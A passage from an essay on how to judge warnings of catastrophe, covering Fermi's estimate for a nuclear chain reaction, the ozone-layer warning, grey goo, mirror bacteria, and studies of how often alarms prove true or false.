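The facts gave less support to Yudkowsky's hope for variety. Only three isotopes that neutrons can split survive in quantity on Earth: thorium-232, uranium-238 and uranium-235. The first two split only when a fast neutron hits them, and most neutrons slow down before they can split one. Physicists therefore distinguish fissionable nuclei, which neutrons can split, from fissile ones, which can sustain a chain reaction. Of the three, only uranium-235 is fissile.

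Uranium-235 survived almost by accident. Its half-life is about 700 million years, and the Earth is roughly six and a half times as old, so about one in ninety of the original atoms remains. If the half-life were half as long, about one in eight thousand would remain, and uranium-235 would make up less than 0.01 per cent of natural uranium. Uranium-233 and plutonium-239, the next fissile isotopes the readers considered, have half-lives thousands of times shorter, and the Earth's original stock of them is gone.

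Even at today's 0.7 per cent uranium-235, natural uranium can only just sustain a chain reaction. A slow neutron is over 200 times as likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus as to be captured by a uranium-238 nucleus, according to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects. But uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei by about 136 to 1, so in natural uranium splitting is only about one and a half times as likely as capture, before counting other losses. Physicists could not have got round this by using plutonium, because making it in quantity takes a reactor, and the first reactor ran on the uranium-235 in natural uranium. Without that isotope, they would have had to make their first plutonium in particle accelerators, which would have taken an enormous amount of energy.

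### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky found this argument plausible. He wrote in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013) that if every route to a bomb depended on uranium-235, Fermi's estimate "may have actually been justifiable", because nuclear weapons had been "almost impossible". He still couldn't see why Fermi should have said ten per cent rather than two or fifty.

He then asked for other cases in which scientists had reasoned well but wrongly concluded that a technology was impossible. Apart from Fermi, he could think only of Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age, which wasn't about a technology. One reader suggested graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Theorists had good reasons to think two-dimensional crystals were unstable, yet Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in 2004. Another reader replied that the theorists were right about a free sheet,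 which tends to scroll up, but had forgotten that it can be put on a backing. If so, they made the same kind of mistake as Harrington in 1940, when she took one result about uranium in water to cover every arrangement.

The concession may be too generous to Fermi. The scarcity of uranium-235 cannot have been his reason, because Bohr worked out that isotope's role only in February 1939, at about the time of the conversation. Experimenters had also already seen fission in the surviving uranium-235, though they did not know which isotope was responsible. Slow neutrons do not split uranium-238, and *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that Hahn and Strassmann were suggesting in January that fission by slow neutrons might release more neutrons. By the time Rabi asked his question, the main unknowns were how many neutrons fission released and how many the surrounding material would absorb.

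After the concession, Yudkowsky no longer had the example he wanted of a famous scientist giving a low probability with no possible justification. He could still fairly ask a doubter to give a reason based on the physics.

### How the same facts give 11 per cent or 62

The table lists what had to be true for a chain reaction, with invented credences for a doubter and a believer in early 1939. Each credence assumes that the conditions above it hold, so multiplying one person's credences gives their probability that all the conditions hold.

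| What had to be true | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| It releases enough of them | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Some arrangement avoids losing too many | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| A fissile isotope exists in quantity | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| *Chain reaction possible* | *0.18* | *0.73* |
| Someone can separate the isotope | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| *Bomb possible* | *0.11* | *0.62* |

The doubter thinks each fact is more likely than not to be true, but gives the bomb only an 11 per cent chance. The believer is only moderately more confident about each fact, but gives the bomb a 62 per cent chance.

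Fermi gave the chain reaction ten per cent, so he was more pessimistic than this doubter. Fermi had thought of neutron emission himself, and Szilard had given him a good reason to expect it. If he put its probability at 0.9, he must have given everything else the reaction required about one chance in nine, and Szilard recorded no reason for that. Ten per cent therefore looks too low. But the believer's 0.90 for enough neutrons also lacked support, since nobody had yet counted any.

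Yudkowsky warned about lists like this one in the comments under *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, where he complained that people drive a probability down by listing everything that must go right but not the different ways in which it could. Suppose the doubter's 0.60 for avoiding losses covered only ordinary water. *An Early History of Heavy Water* names three other materials that work with natural uranium: heavy water, very pure graphite and beryllium. An even chance that at least one of these works if water fails raises the 0.60 to 0.80. An even chance of finding another bomb material if separation fails raises the last figure to 0.80 as well. The probability of a bomb then rises from 11 to 19 per cent. The warning was fair, but a doubter who allows for it still thinks a bomb unlikely.

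New measurements make a bigger difference. After experiments in March 1939 found about two neutrons per fission, the doubter could treat the first two facts as nearly settled. That raises the probability of a chain reaction from 18 to about 42 per cent and of a bomb from 11 to about 25. By that spring many physicists had also come to think a chain reaction "a possibility well worth investigating", according to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008). The separation of uranium-235 remained in doubt for longer. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) notes that the MAUD report, a secret assessment by British scientists in 1941, still made a weapon conditional on it.

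### What one outcome can show about a method

The success of the chain reaction is only weak evidence that Szilard's way of thinking was better than Fermi's. Suppose Fermi was either well calibrated, so that one in ten of the ideas he gave ten per cent turned out true, or too pessimistic, so that three in ten did. The chain reaction was three times as probable if he was too pessimistic, so its success multiplies the odds that he was by three. But each idea he gave ten per cent that turned out false multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Four or five such ideas would cancel the effect of the chain reaction, and a working physicist must doubt far more ideas than that in a career.

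We can be even less certain how likely Szilard thought a chain reaction was, because he gave no number and his policy of preparing for one would have made sense even at ten per cent.

Even the factor of three holds only if somebody picked this case without knowing how it ended. People retell it because the chain reaction worked. A writer who looks for eminent scientists who were wrong will find some whether such scientists are usually or rarely wrong, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

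### Aird's objections

Michael Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, made this point against Ord and Yudkowsky in *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020). Aird agreed with their conclusion that nobody should stake their life on an expert's confident dismissal of a technology, but argued that they had supported it with a few stories that were less clear than they suggested.

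The best known of these, apart from the nuclear ones, is Wilbur Wright's guess that flight was fifty years off, which Ord and Yudkowsky both cite. The evidence is a 1908 speech in France in which Wright confessed to having told his brother Orville this in 1901. Aird suggested that Wright might have invented the remark to make his success more impressive, exaggerated it in memory, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Even if he meant it, he said it privately and, as far as the speech shows, only once, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

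Aird found the nuclear cases unclear too. Rutherford's "moonshine" speech provoked Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong, which Aird thought made Rutherford's failed prediction less surprising. Yudkowsky had also cited the secrecy of the bomb project as evidence that a new technology can arrive unannounced. Aird replied that this was a wartime military programme, and that British, German and Soviet scientists had their own programmes and knew that a bomb might be possible. Fermi might have been well calibrated, since events given a ten per cent chance should happen about one time in ten.

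The number of cases and the way people found them matter more than any of these details. Aird counted four, and noted that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all drawn on the same small set. In a footnote Aird guessed that someone searching for expert mistakes would be almost as likely to find four good ones if experts were right 99 per cent of the time as if they were right 1 per cent of the time. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose experts have made a thousand forecasts about new technologies. If each had a 99 per cent chance of being right, about ten would be wrong on average, and the chance of at least four being wrong would be about 99 per cent. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the chance of at least four being wrong would be almost 100 per cent. Finding four mistakes therefore favours the view that experts are usually wrong by a likelihood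 ratio of only about 1.01. The four cases do refute the view that experts are never wrong about such things, and Aird accepted that some people hold something close to that view.

One commenter dismissed most of this as speculation because Aird had not shown any of the stories to be false. Aird did not disprove the Wright story, but a doubtful anecdote is weaker evidence even when nobody can disprove it. The commenter argued more convincingly that the Rutherford case supports Ord and Yudkowsky, because a forecast that brings about its own failure shows how hard technology is to predict. Aird largely conceded this.

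### "Remote possibility"

The most serious reply to Aird was about Fermi's wording. Most people who hear an expert call something a remote possibility would think of a chance far below ten per cent, and Aird agreed. Even if Fermi's number was reasonable, his description of it was misleading. A commenter argued that, for anyone deciding what to do, a good forecast that gives listeners the wrong idea is little better than a wrong one. If experts who privately believe the chance is ten per cent feel they ought to say "remote", the public cannot tell from their statements whether a danger is close.

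Ord's readers were in a similar position. His main text quotes Fermi's "remote possibility", and the ten per cent appears only in a footnote.

Aird answered that people can ask experts for a number, as Rabi did, and one question was enough. This seems to work when the trouble is the expert's wording. When the expert's judgment is poor, a number may make matters worse, because people may rely on a precise figure that is wrong. Even so, a dismissal like Fermi's first one seems worth following up with a request for a number. Szilard could learn almost nothing about Fermi's credence from "Nuts!", but from "ten per cent" he could see that they disagreed less about the physics than about whether to act on it.

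This reply holds whether or not ten per cent was too low, and selection bias weakens it less than it weakens claims about how often experts are wrong. One clear case is enough to show that an expert's dismissive words can hide a probability that would alarm the listener, though it doesn't show how often they do.

### Hindsight

Everyone who has argued about Fermi's number since 1945 has known that a chain reaction was possible. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. In an experiment published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand. Students who had been told an ending tended to rate it as more likely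 than students who had been told none.

Yudkowsky expected this objection and replied that Szilard and Rabi "saw the logic in advance". That is partly true of Szilard, who predicted the neutrons before anyone found them. It is doubtful of Rabi, who in his recorded remark accepted Fermi's ten per cent and objected only to the word "remote". Rabi may have thought the probability was higher, but Szilard doesn't report him saying so.

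Yudkowsky also warned against overcorrecting for hindsight bias, because people can always invent reasons why nobody could have known, and so learn nothing from any surprise. A reader replied that rolling two sixes does not make one in thirty-six a foolish estimate. The comparison holds only if Fermi's evidence supported ten per cent, as the shape of a die supports one in six, and that is disputed.

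Fermi's defenders have also relied on hindsight. Their best argument, the lucky survival of uranium-235, depends on a fact he didn't know when he spoke. If that isotope had decayed twice as fast, physicists might still have discovered fission, with fast neutrons, and Szilard might still have warned of a bomb. But no practical bomb would have followed for decades, and writers might now cite Fermi's ten per cent as an example of someone giving an alarmist too much credit.

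The case is therefore a poor guide to how far anyone should trust an extrapolation over an expert's doubt. Judging that would require a list of such warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out. Rabi's objection doesn't depend on such a list, because he took Fermi's own ten per cent and asked why it wasn't enough to act on.

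## How have other warnings of this kind turned out?

After Szilard, other scientists also reasoned from accepted facts to disasters that few people expected. Two chemists who warned about the ozone layer in 1974 were right, though the worst damage happened in a place and through a process they had not foreseen. Self-replicating nanomachines, which alarmed some writers from the 1980s on, still do not exist. Biologists are debating a 2024 warning that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules could kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale.

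### The ozone layer

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators because these gases react with almost nothing. By the early 1970s, chemists had measured the two most common CFCs in the lower atmosphere and found roughly as much as industry had ever made, so apparently nothing near the ground was destroying them. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up. Rain does not remove CFCs, because they barely dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere cannot break them down. They would therefore drift upwards for decades until, more than 20 kilometres up, higher-energy ultraviolet light split off their chlorine atoms.

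At that height there is ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Chlorine destroys it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and can destroy more ozone. Chemists already accepted that nitrogen oxides destroyed ozone in a similar cycle. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out the chlorine cycle independently in the same year.

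Molina and Rowland published their argument in June 1974. They estimated that if production stayed at its 1972 level, the concentration of CFCs would rise to between 10 and 30 times what it was then. The gases would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth, which was comparable to the natural supply of nitric oxide that helped set the ozone level. They gave their first figures for ozone loss in September, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. If production grew by 10 per cent a year until 1990 and then held steady, they said, the loss would be 5 to 7 per cent by 1995 and 30 to 50 per cent by 2050.

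The manufacturers objected that this was a theory built on computer models and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. But the lack of a measured loss was weak evidence against the theory, because CFCs take decades to reach the upper atmosphere in quantity. Even if Molina and Rowland were right, there would have been little loss to measure in 1974.

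Independent scientists disputed the warning that CFCs would deplete ozone much less than the manufacturers did. In 1975 Lubkin reported in *Physics Today* that a federal task force had called the release of CFCs a "legitimate cause for concern". The next year a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences accepted that CFCs could destroy ozone in this way and estimated an eventual loss of about 7 per cent, with a range from 2 to 20, but advised waiting up to two years before regulating. About half of the two main CFCs went into spray cans, where substitutes were available, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978. Production for other purposes kept growing.

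The academy kept revising its estimate as chemists remeasured reaction rates and added reactions to their models. The estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Anyone who deferred to the best expert judgment would have been less worried in 1984 than at any time since the warning.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists attributed the loss to air movements and others to the solar cycle. The cause turned out to be chlorine, acting through chemical reactions that the models did not include.

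Most chlorine in the upper atmosphere is held in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that don't destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter the air there cools to about −80°C, which is cold enough for thin clouds to form. The two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which spring sunlight splits into atoms. So much chlorine monoxide then builds up that its molecules pair off, and sunlight breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine. This cycle destroys ozone without free oxygen atoms, which are scarce over the pole in spring. Molina and Rowland had calculated only reactions between gases and pointed out in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles.

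In September 1987 a NASA research aircraft flying out of Chile found chlorine monoxide abundant exactly where ozone was missing. Without waiting for the results, governments agreed that month on a protocol to control CFC emissions, and in 1992 they revised it to ban further manufacture (*This Week's Citation Classic*, 1987). Emissions fell steeply.

Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism but wrong about where it would do the most harm. Model uncertainty, which people usually cite as a reason to discount a warning, led specialists to underestimate the harm in this case. But the case is a weaker precedent for a lone warner than its retellings suggest, because other chemists identified the same ozone-destroying cycle within months and a national academy backed it within about two years. People still disagreed about how much ozone would be lost and whether to act before anyone had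 observed the loss.

### Machines that copy themselves

The engineer Eric Drexler also started from a solid fact, that every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following coded instructions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he argued that engineers could design sturdier machines, which he named assemblers, that would position reactive molecules one at a time and so build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Assemblers could also copy themselves. If each copy took a thousand seconds to make, one assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth within two days if their raw materials lasted. The fear that such machines might escape and consume the living world became known as "grey goo".

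Chemists accepted that ribosomes exist and that doubling is fast. The doubtful step was the inference from ribosomes, which string amino acids together in water, to a machine that can build nearly anything. In 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued against this step in *Scientific American*. He wrote that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many tiny "fingers", and that there would be no room for them all because the fingers are themselves made of atoms. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

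In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. Smalley had ruled out a design that Drexler did not defend, while Drexler had shown that molecular machines can do some precise chemistry but not that they can do the general kind he needed. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the question, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions of such a system, and recommended experiments.

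By then Drexler still believed in the technology but had softened his account of the danger. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-ranging machines that copied themselves. Small factories could do the work with machinery that was fixed in place and fed special materials, so it could not run wild. He thought someone might still build a runaway replicator deliberately, but he now worried more about new weapons and arms races. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo".

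The most confident forecast of disaster came from Yudkowsky when he was about twenty. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of his forecasting record, quotes an essay he last revised in 1999, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed Drexler was then saying 2013. He also recalled a graph of the smallest size at which people could manipulate materials, which reached the scale of atoms around 2035. He rejected that date because laboratories had already spelled out "IBM" in single xenon atoms and could make artificial atoms. He thought deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was virtually certain and would lead to extinction unless somebody built a superintelligent machine first.

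The date he predicted passed sixteen years ago, and the technology still hasn't arrived. He took impressive demonstrations as a sign that the whole technology was close, but moving atoms around on a cold metal surface is a long way from building a machine that builds machines. His claim about extinction is harder to judge because it depended on that technology. Like Szilard before 1939, he argued about what would follow if something could be made to work, but unlike Szilard's idea, his hasn't been made to work. The critique concedes that it may be unfair to bring up something he wrote so long ago, but counts the episode against him, partly because it so closely resembles his later view of AI.

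The famine forecasts of the late 1960s failed sooner and more plainly. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. William and Paul Paddock had published *Famine 1975!* the year before. Both books extrapolated trends in population and food production. The population trend held, but food production grew faster than expected because farmers in Asia adopted short-stemmed wheat and rice that put more of their growth into grain. The new wheat was already growing in Indian trial plots when the books came out, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Famines did kill people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia among other places, but the toll was in the millions rather than the hundreds of millions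 Ehrlich forecast.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse everything at once.

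In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check. Experiments with mirror-image proteins show that the body has trouble breaking them down and does not reliably make antibodies to them. The group inferred that mirror bacteria might spread with little to stop them, and could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

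Adamala and colleagues were careful in their warning. They gave no probability, called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and judged that the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away. They asked that nobody create such organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be dangerous. They wanted no new limits on most work with mirror-image molecules, some of which may make good drugs.

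The warning had 38 signatories. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, counted two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies in the group. It also included people who had been trying to build mirror cells, some of whom had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 for that work, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes how scientists who had favoured mirror bacteria changed their minds. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to choose exciting projects for a foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, recalled that "everybody thought this was cool" and that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. Chemists at Purdue University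 had pointed out the danger in 1992, soon after the first synthesis of a mirror-image protein, but biologists thought the prospect too remote to examine.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did examine it, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he took his worry to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find the flaw, and none could. The group that formed around them did its best to refute the idea and failed, Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, told Zimmer (2024) of the *New York Times*.

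The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. When he checked the argument, he looked at what has to happen before the body makes them. Cells must first detect the invader and seize it, and they do both with molecules that are themselves handed. Relman found that the argument contained something new to every expert he consulted. Their earlier lack of concern is therefore weak evidence of how they would have judged the argument. Einstein was in a similar position in the spring of 1939, when he had not yet heard that a chain reaction was possible.

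Several of these people had something to lose by being convinced. Glass said he began to feel ill as he saw where twenty years of his own work might lead, and Kate Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells. Scientists seldom abandon a funded project, so these changes of mind are fairly strong evidence that the argument is good. The number of signatures is weaker evidence, because the group grew by personal contact, with support from a funder already concerned about catastrophic risks, and biologists who heard the argument and were unconvinced had no reason to join.

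Some scientists were not worried about mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, who engineers synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Ornes reports that he ranked the danger about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Others have objected that bacteria are coated in sugars called glycans, which already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, so an immune system might recognize a mirror bacterium better than it recognizes mirror-image proteins alone. Researchers can test this on separate molecules without making an organism.

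The fullest reply came from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that a mirror-image organism is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror-image protein fragment, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He proposed treating that achievement as a checkpoint, because there would still be time to write rules afterwards. Most of his argument is about how soon a mirror organism could exist and how much research to restrict, not whether one would be dangerous. He agrees that a ban on creating anything that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial.

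Glass said that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad, a remark that Smithsonian Magazine repeated, though Ellington has doubts. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to one. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General published a brief on the risks. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the news site kz24.news, reports that in July the research organization RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. It also reports that British government advisers thought reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

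The warning about mirror life also rests on a forecast of what scientists would do. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the long technical report behind the *Science* article concluded that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised the alarm. So the signatories published the forecast to keep it from coming true.

### Looking for a rate

These cases, like the nuclear one, are famous or recent, so they are a poor sample. A few researchers have examined longer lists and reached very different answers.

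At one extreme, PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) reports that the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong examined 26 past alarms and judged every one either false or so exaggerated that the remedy did more harm than the problem. They chose the 26 as analogies to global warming, which PJ Media also presents as a false alarm. One of the 26 is the campaign against the insecticide DDT, which PJ Media treats as a mistaken claim about cancer, without mentioning the harm to wildlife.

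Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), came close to the opposite result. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which somebody had alleged that regulators overreacted, and found 88. They then checked each against reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was not there. Their list breaks down like this:

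| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figure of four in 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that really were false alarms. It doesn't directly measure how often warnings are false. A warning that everyone quickly dropped probably wouldn't be on the list. The count also depends heavily on the rule that regulators must have acted. The claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism was false, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated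 alarms were false, which is unlikely, there would be 15 false alarms against 28 real risks.

Of the four, the swine flu case is closer to the subject than saccharin. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus of 1918, and one of them died. New strains had always led to epidemics, and they tended to appear in small numbers late in one season and return in force the next. Epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed nearly due. The experts whom President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease, Guillain–Barré syndrome, was more common among them. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong, given what scientists believed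 and how many might have died. Still, the case shows that an extrapolation can fail even when every expert consulted endorses it, particularly if it rests on a cycle observed three times.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless had chosen them because they were controversial, when the outcome of many was still uncertain. Mazur judged the warnings with some thirty more years of knowledge and found 18 true and 13 false, or 58 per cent true. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent.

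Mazur also found that the source of a warning was an early clue to whether it was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The amount of press coverage made no difference. Rachel Carson, who warned about DDT as a writer and not as a research scientist, was an exception. Experts who grade old warnings also disagree about them. The 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries is classed as a false alarm in the review of Mazur's book, but Hansen and Tickner consider it unsettled.

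Mazur's 58 per cent does not apply to the warnings in this section. His cases were mostly about existing products that might be poisoning people, such as pesticides, drugs and food additives. Few required predicting that a technology would work, which was the hard part for Szilard and Drexler. His cases had also become public controversies, so some people had already taken them seriously.

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy studied people who had foreseen disasters and been ignored, including the marine scientist Ivor van Heerden, who warned about the flooding of New Orleans, and Harry Markopolos, who warned about Bernard Madoff's fraud. They used these cases to identify signs that a warning may be correct. The person giving it is a proven technical expert, reasons from data, asks questions that others do not, and feels personally responsible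 for raising the alarm. Other signs include officials who each think the matter is somebody else's job, and critics who reject the warning because nothing like it has happened before.

The list is sensible, but Clarke and Eddy drew it from warners they already knew to be right. Testing whether the signs distinguish true warners from false ones would require looking for them in people who were wrong. The Paddocks were wrong, yet they knew agriculture and development at first hand, worked from data and felt the urgency. Yudkowsky, whom Clarke and Eddy include among their still undecided cases, felt a similar urgency about nanotechnology in 1999.

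Accuracy scores for long-range technology forecasts might help with the step missing from Mazur's cases. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for such scores in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019). *Failures in technology forecasting* quotes his observation that people argue about such forecasting by listing either hits or misses. He found that collections of old forecasts settled little, because most were too vague to score or lacked a probability, and there was seldom a simple alternative method to compare them with.

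Studies that scored past forecasts have had mixed results. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts assess 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 and found them fairly accurate, more so for information technology than for weapons and other physical systems. Volunteers organized by Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 to be false. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked experts' 25-year predictions about world politics. The experts had done better than well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. These studies don't give a rate for catastrophes, but they suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the subject, so a single figure for "technology forecasts" would mislead.

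### What the record leaves out

Even a much larger study would face gaps in the record. Suppose that 20 of every 100 warnings are true. If people remember nine in ten of the true ones and one in ten of the false, they will recall 18 that came true and 8 that did not, and conclude that warnings are right about 70 per cent of the time. PJ Media complains that newspapers give an alarm more prominence than its collapse, so readers go on believing it. Memory can also err the other way, because a forecaster's enemies have reason to keep bringing up the failures. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes its own examples as cherry-picked and acknowledges that a fuller review would be kinder to Yudkowsky.

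A successful warning can also look like a false one. If half of those twenty true warnings lead people to prevent the disaster, an observer who counts disasters will find ten and put the rate of true warnings at 10 per cent. The warning about CFCs is the clearest case. According to a UN estimate, cited in slides from a 2013 talk for the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, controls on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Nobody can identify the people who were spared, and the figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the controls. In 1994 a book by Joseph Bast and two co-authors still treated the destruction of the ozone layer as an unfounded scare, which is why ozone depletion is number 29 on Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms.

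The record of extinction warnings is also hard to interpret, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. If a hundred planets like ours each faced ten dangers in turn, and each danger had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, about 35 planets would survive. Historians on each of those planets would find ten warnings of extinction and no extinctions, just as they would if the chance had been one in a thousand. Philosophers disagree about what the historians should infer. Some hold that the historians' own existence is evidence of a lower risk, because more planets survive when the risk is low. Others reply that the historians could not have observed anything else. Either way, the fact that people have always predicted the end of the world and it has never come is weaker evidence than an ordinary run of failed forecasts. Setting a date for a technology that then fails to appear,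 as Yudkowsky did in 1999, does count against a forecaster, because plenty of people would have been alive to see it appear.

Smaller disasters leave people alive to study them, so the ozone hole and the atomic bomb can teach something about warnings in general. The warning about mirror life may never provide similar evidence. If governments and funders keep to the moratorium, no one will make a mirror bacterium, and historians won't be able to tell whether it would have been harmless.

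## What makes an extrapolation strong or weak?

People can't use the record of past warnings to estimate how likely a new one is to be right, so they have to judge it mainly by its argument. They have to judge reassurances the same way, because someone who calls a disaster impossible is also extrapolating from known facts to untested conditions.

### Distance from tested conditions

A forecast is usually safer the closer the new conditions are to the tested ones, but the distance depends on what the forecaster measures. Von Foerster and his colleagues felt secure because their population curve ran only 4 per cent past their last observation. They measured that distance in time, when they should have measured it in growth rate. On their curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, which gives a realistic 1.4 per cent a year in 1958 but 14 per cent a year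 in 2020. Hardly any human population has sustained growth above 4 per cent a year through births alone, so their forecast went far outside anything observed.

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is less of a departure from past experience than it seems. It collides protons at energies that no earlier laboratory had reached, and some people feared that this might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have hit the Moon and the Earth's atmosphere at higher energies for billions of years without destroying either.

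*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in the speed of their debris. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, the debris flies on at enormous speed and would probably pass straight through the planet. In a collider, two beams meet head on, so some of the debris could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Moon's survival is therefore not complete evidence that colliders are safe. Physicists had to look at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast debris and have also survived.

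### What a law leaves open

A law is a better guide than a trend because people have tested it in many situations, usually for reasons unrelated to the forecast. But it yields a forecast only when combined with assumptions about the particular case. For example, a few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William Pickering told the public not to expect much speed from them. Air resistance rises with the square of the speed, so the power needed rises with the cube. If 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour takes about 470 horsepower, and he saw no hope of racing a train "with our present devices".

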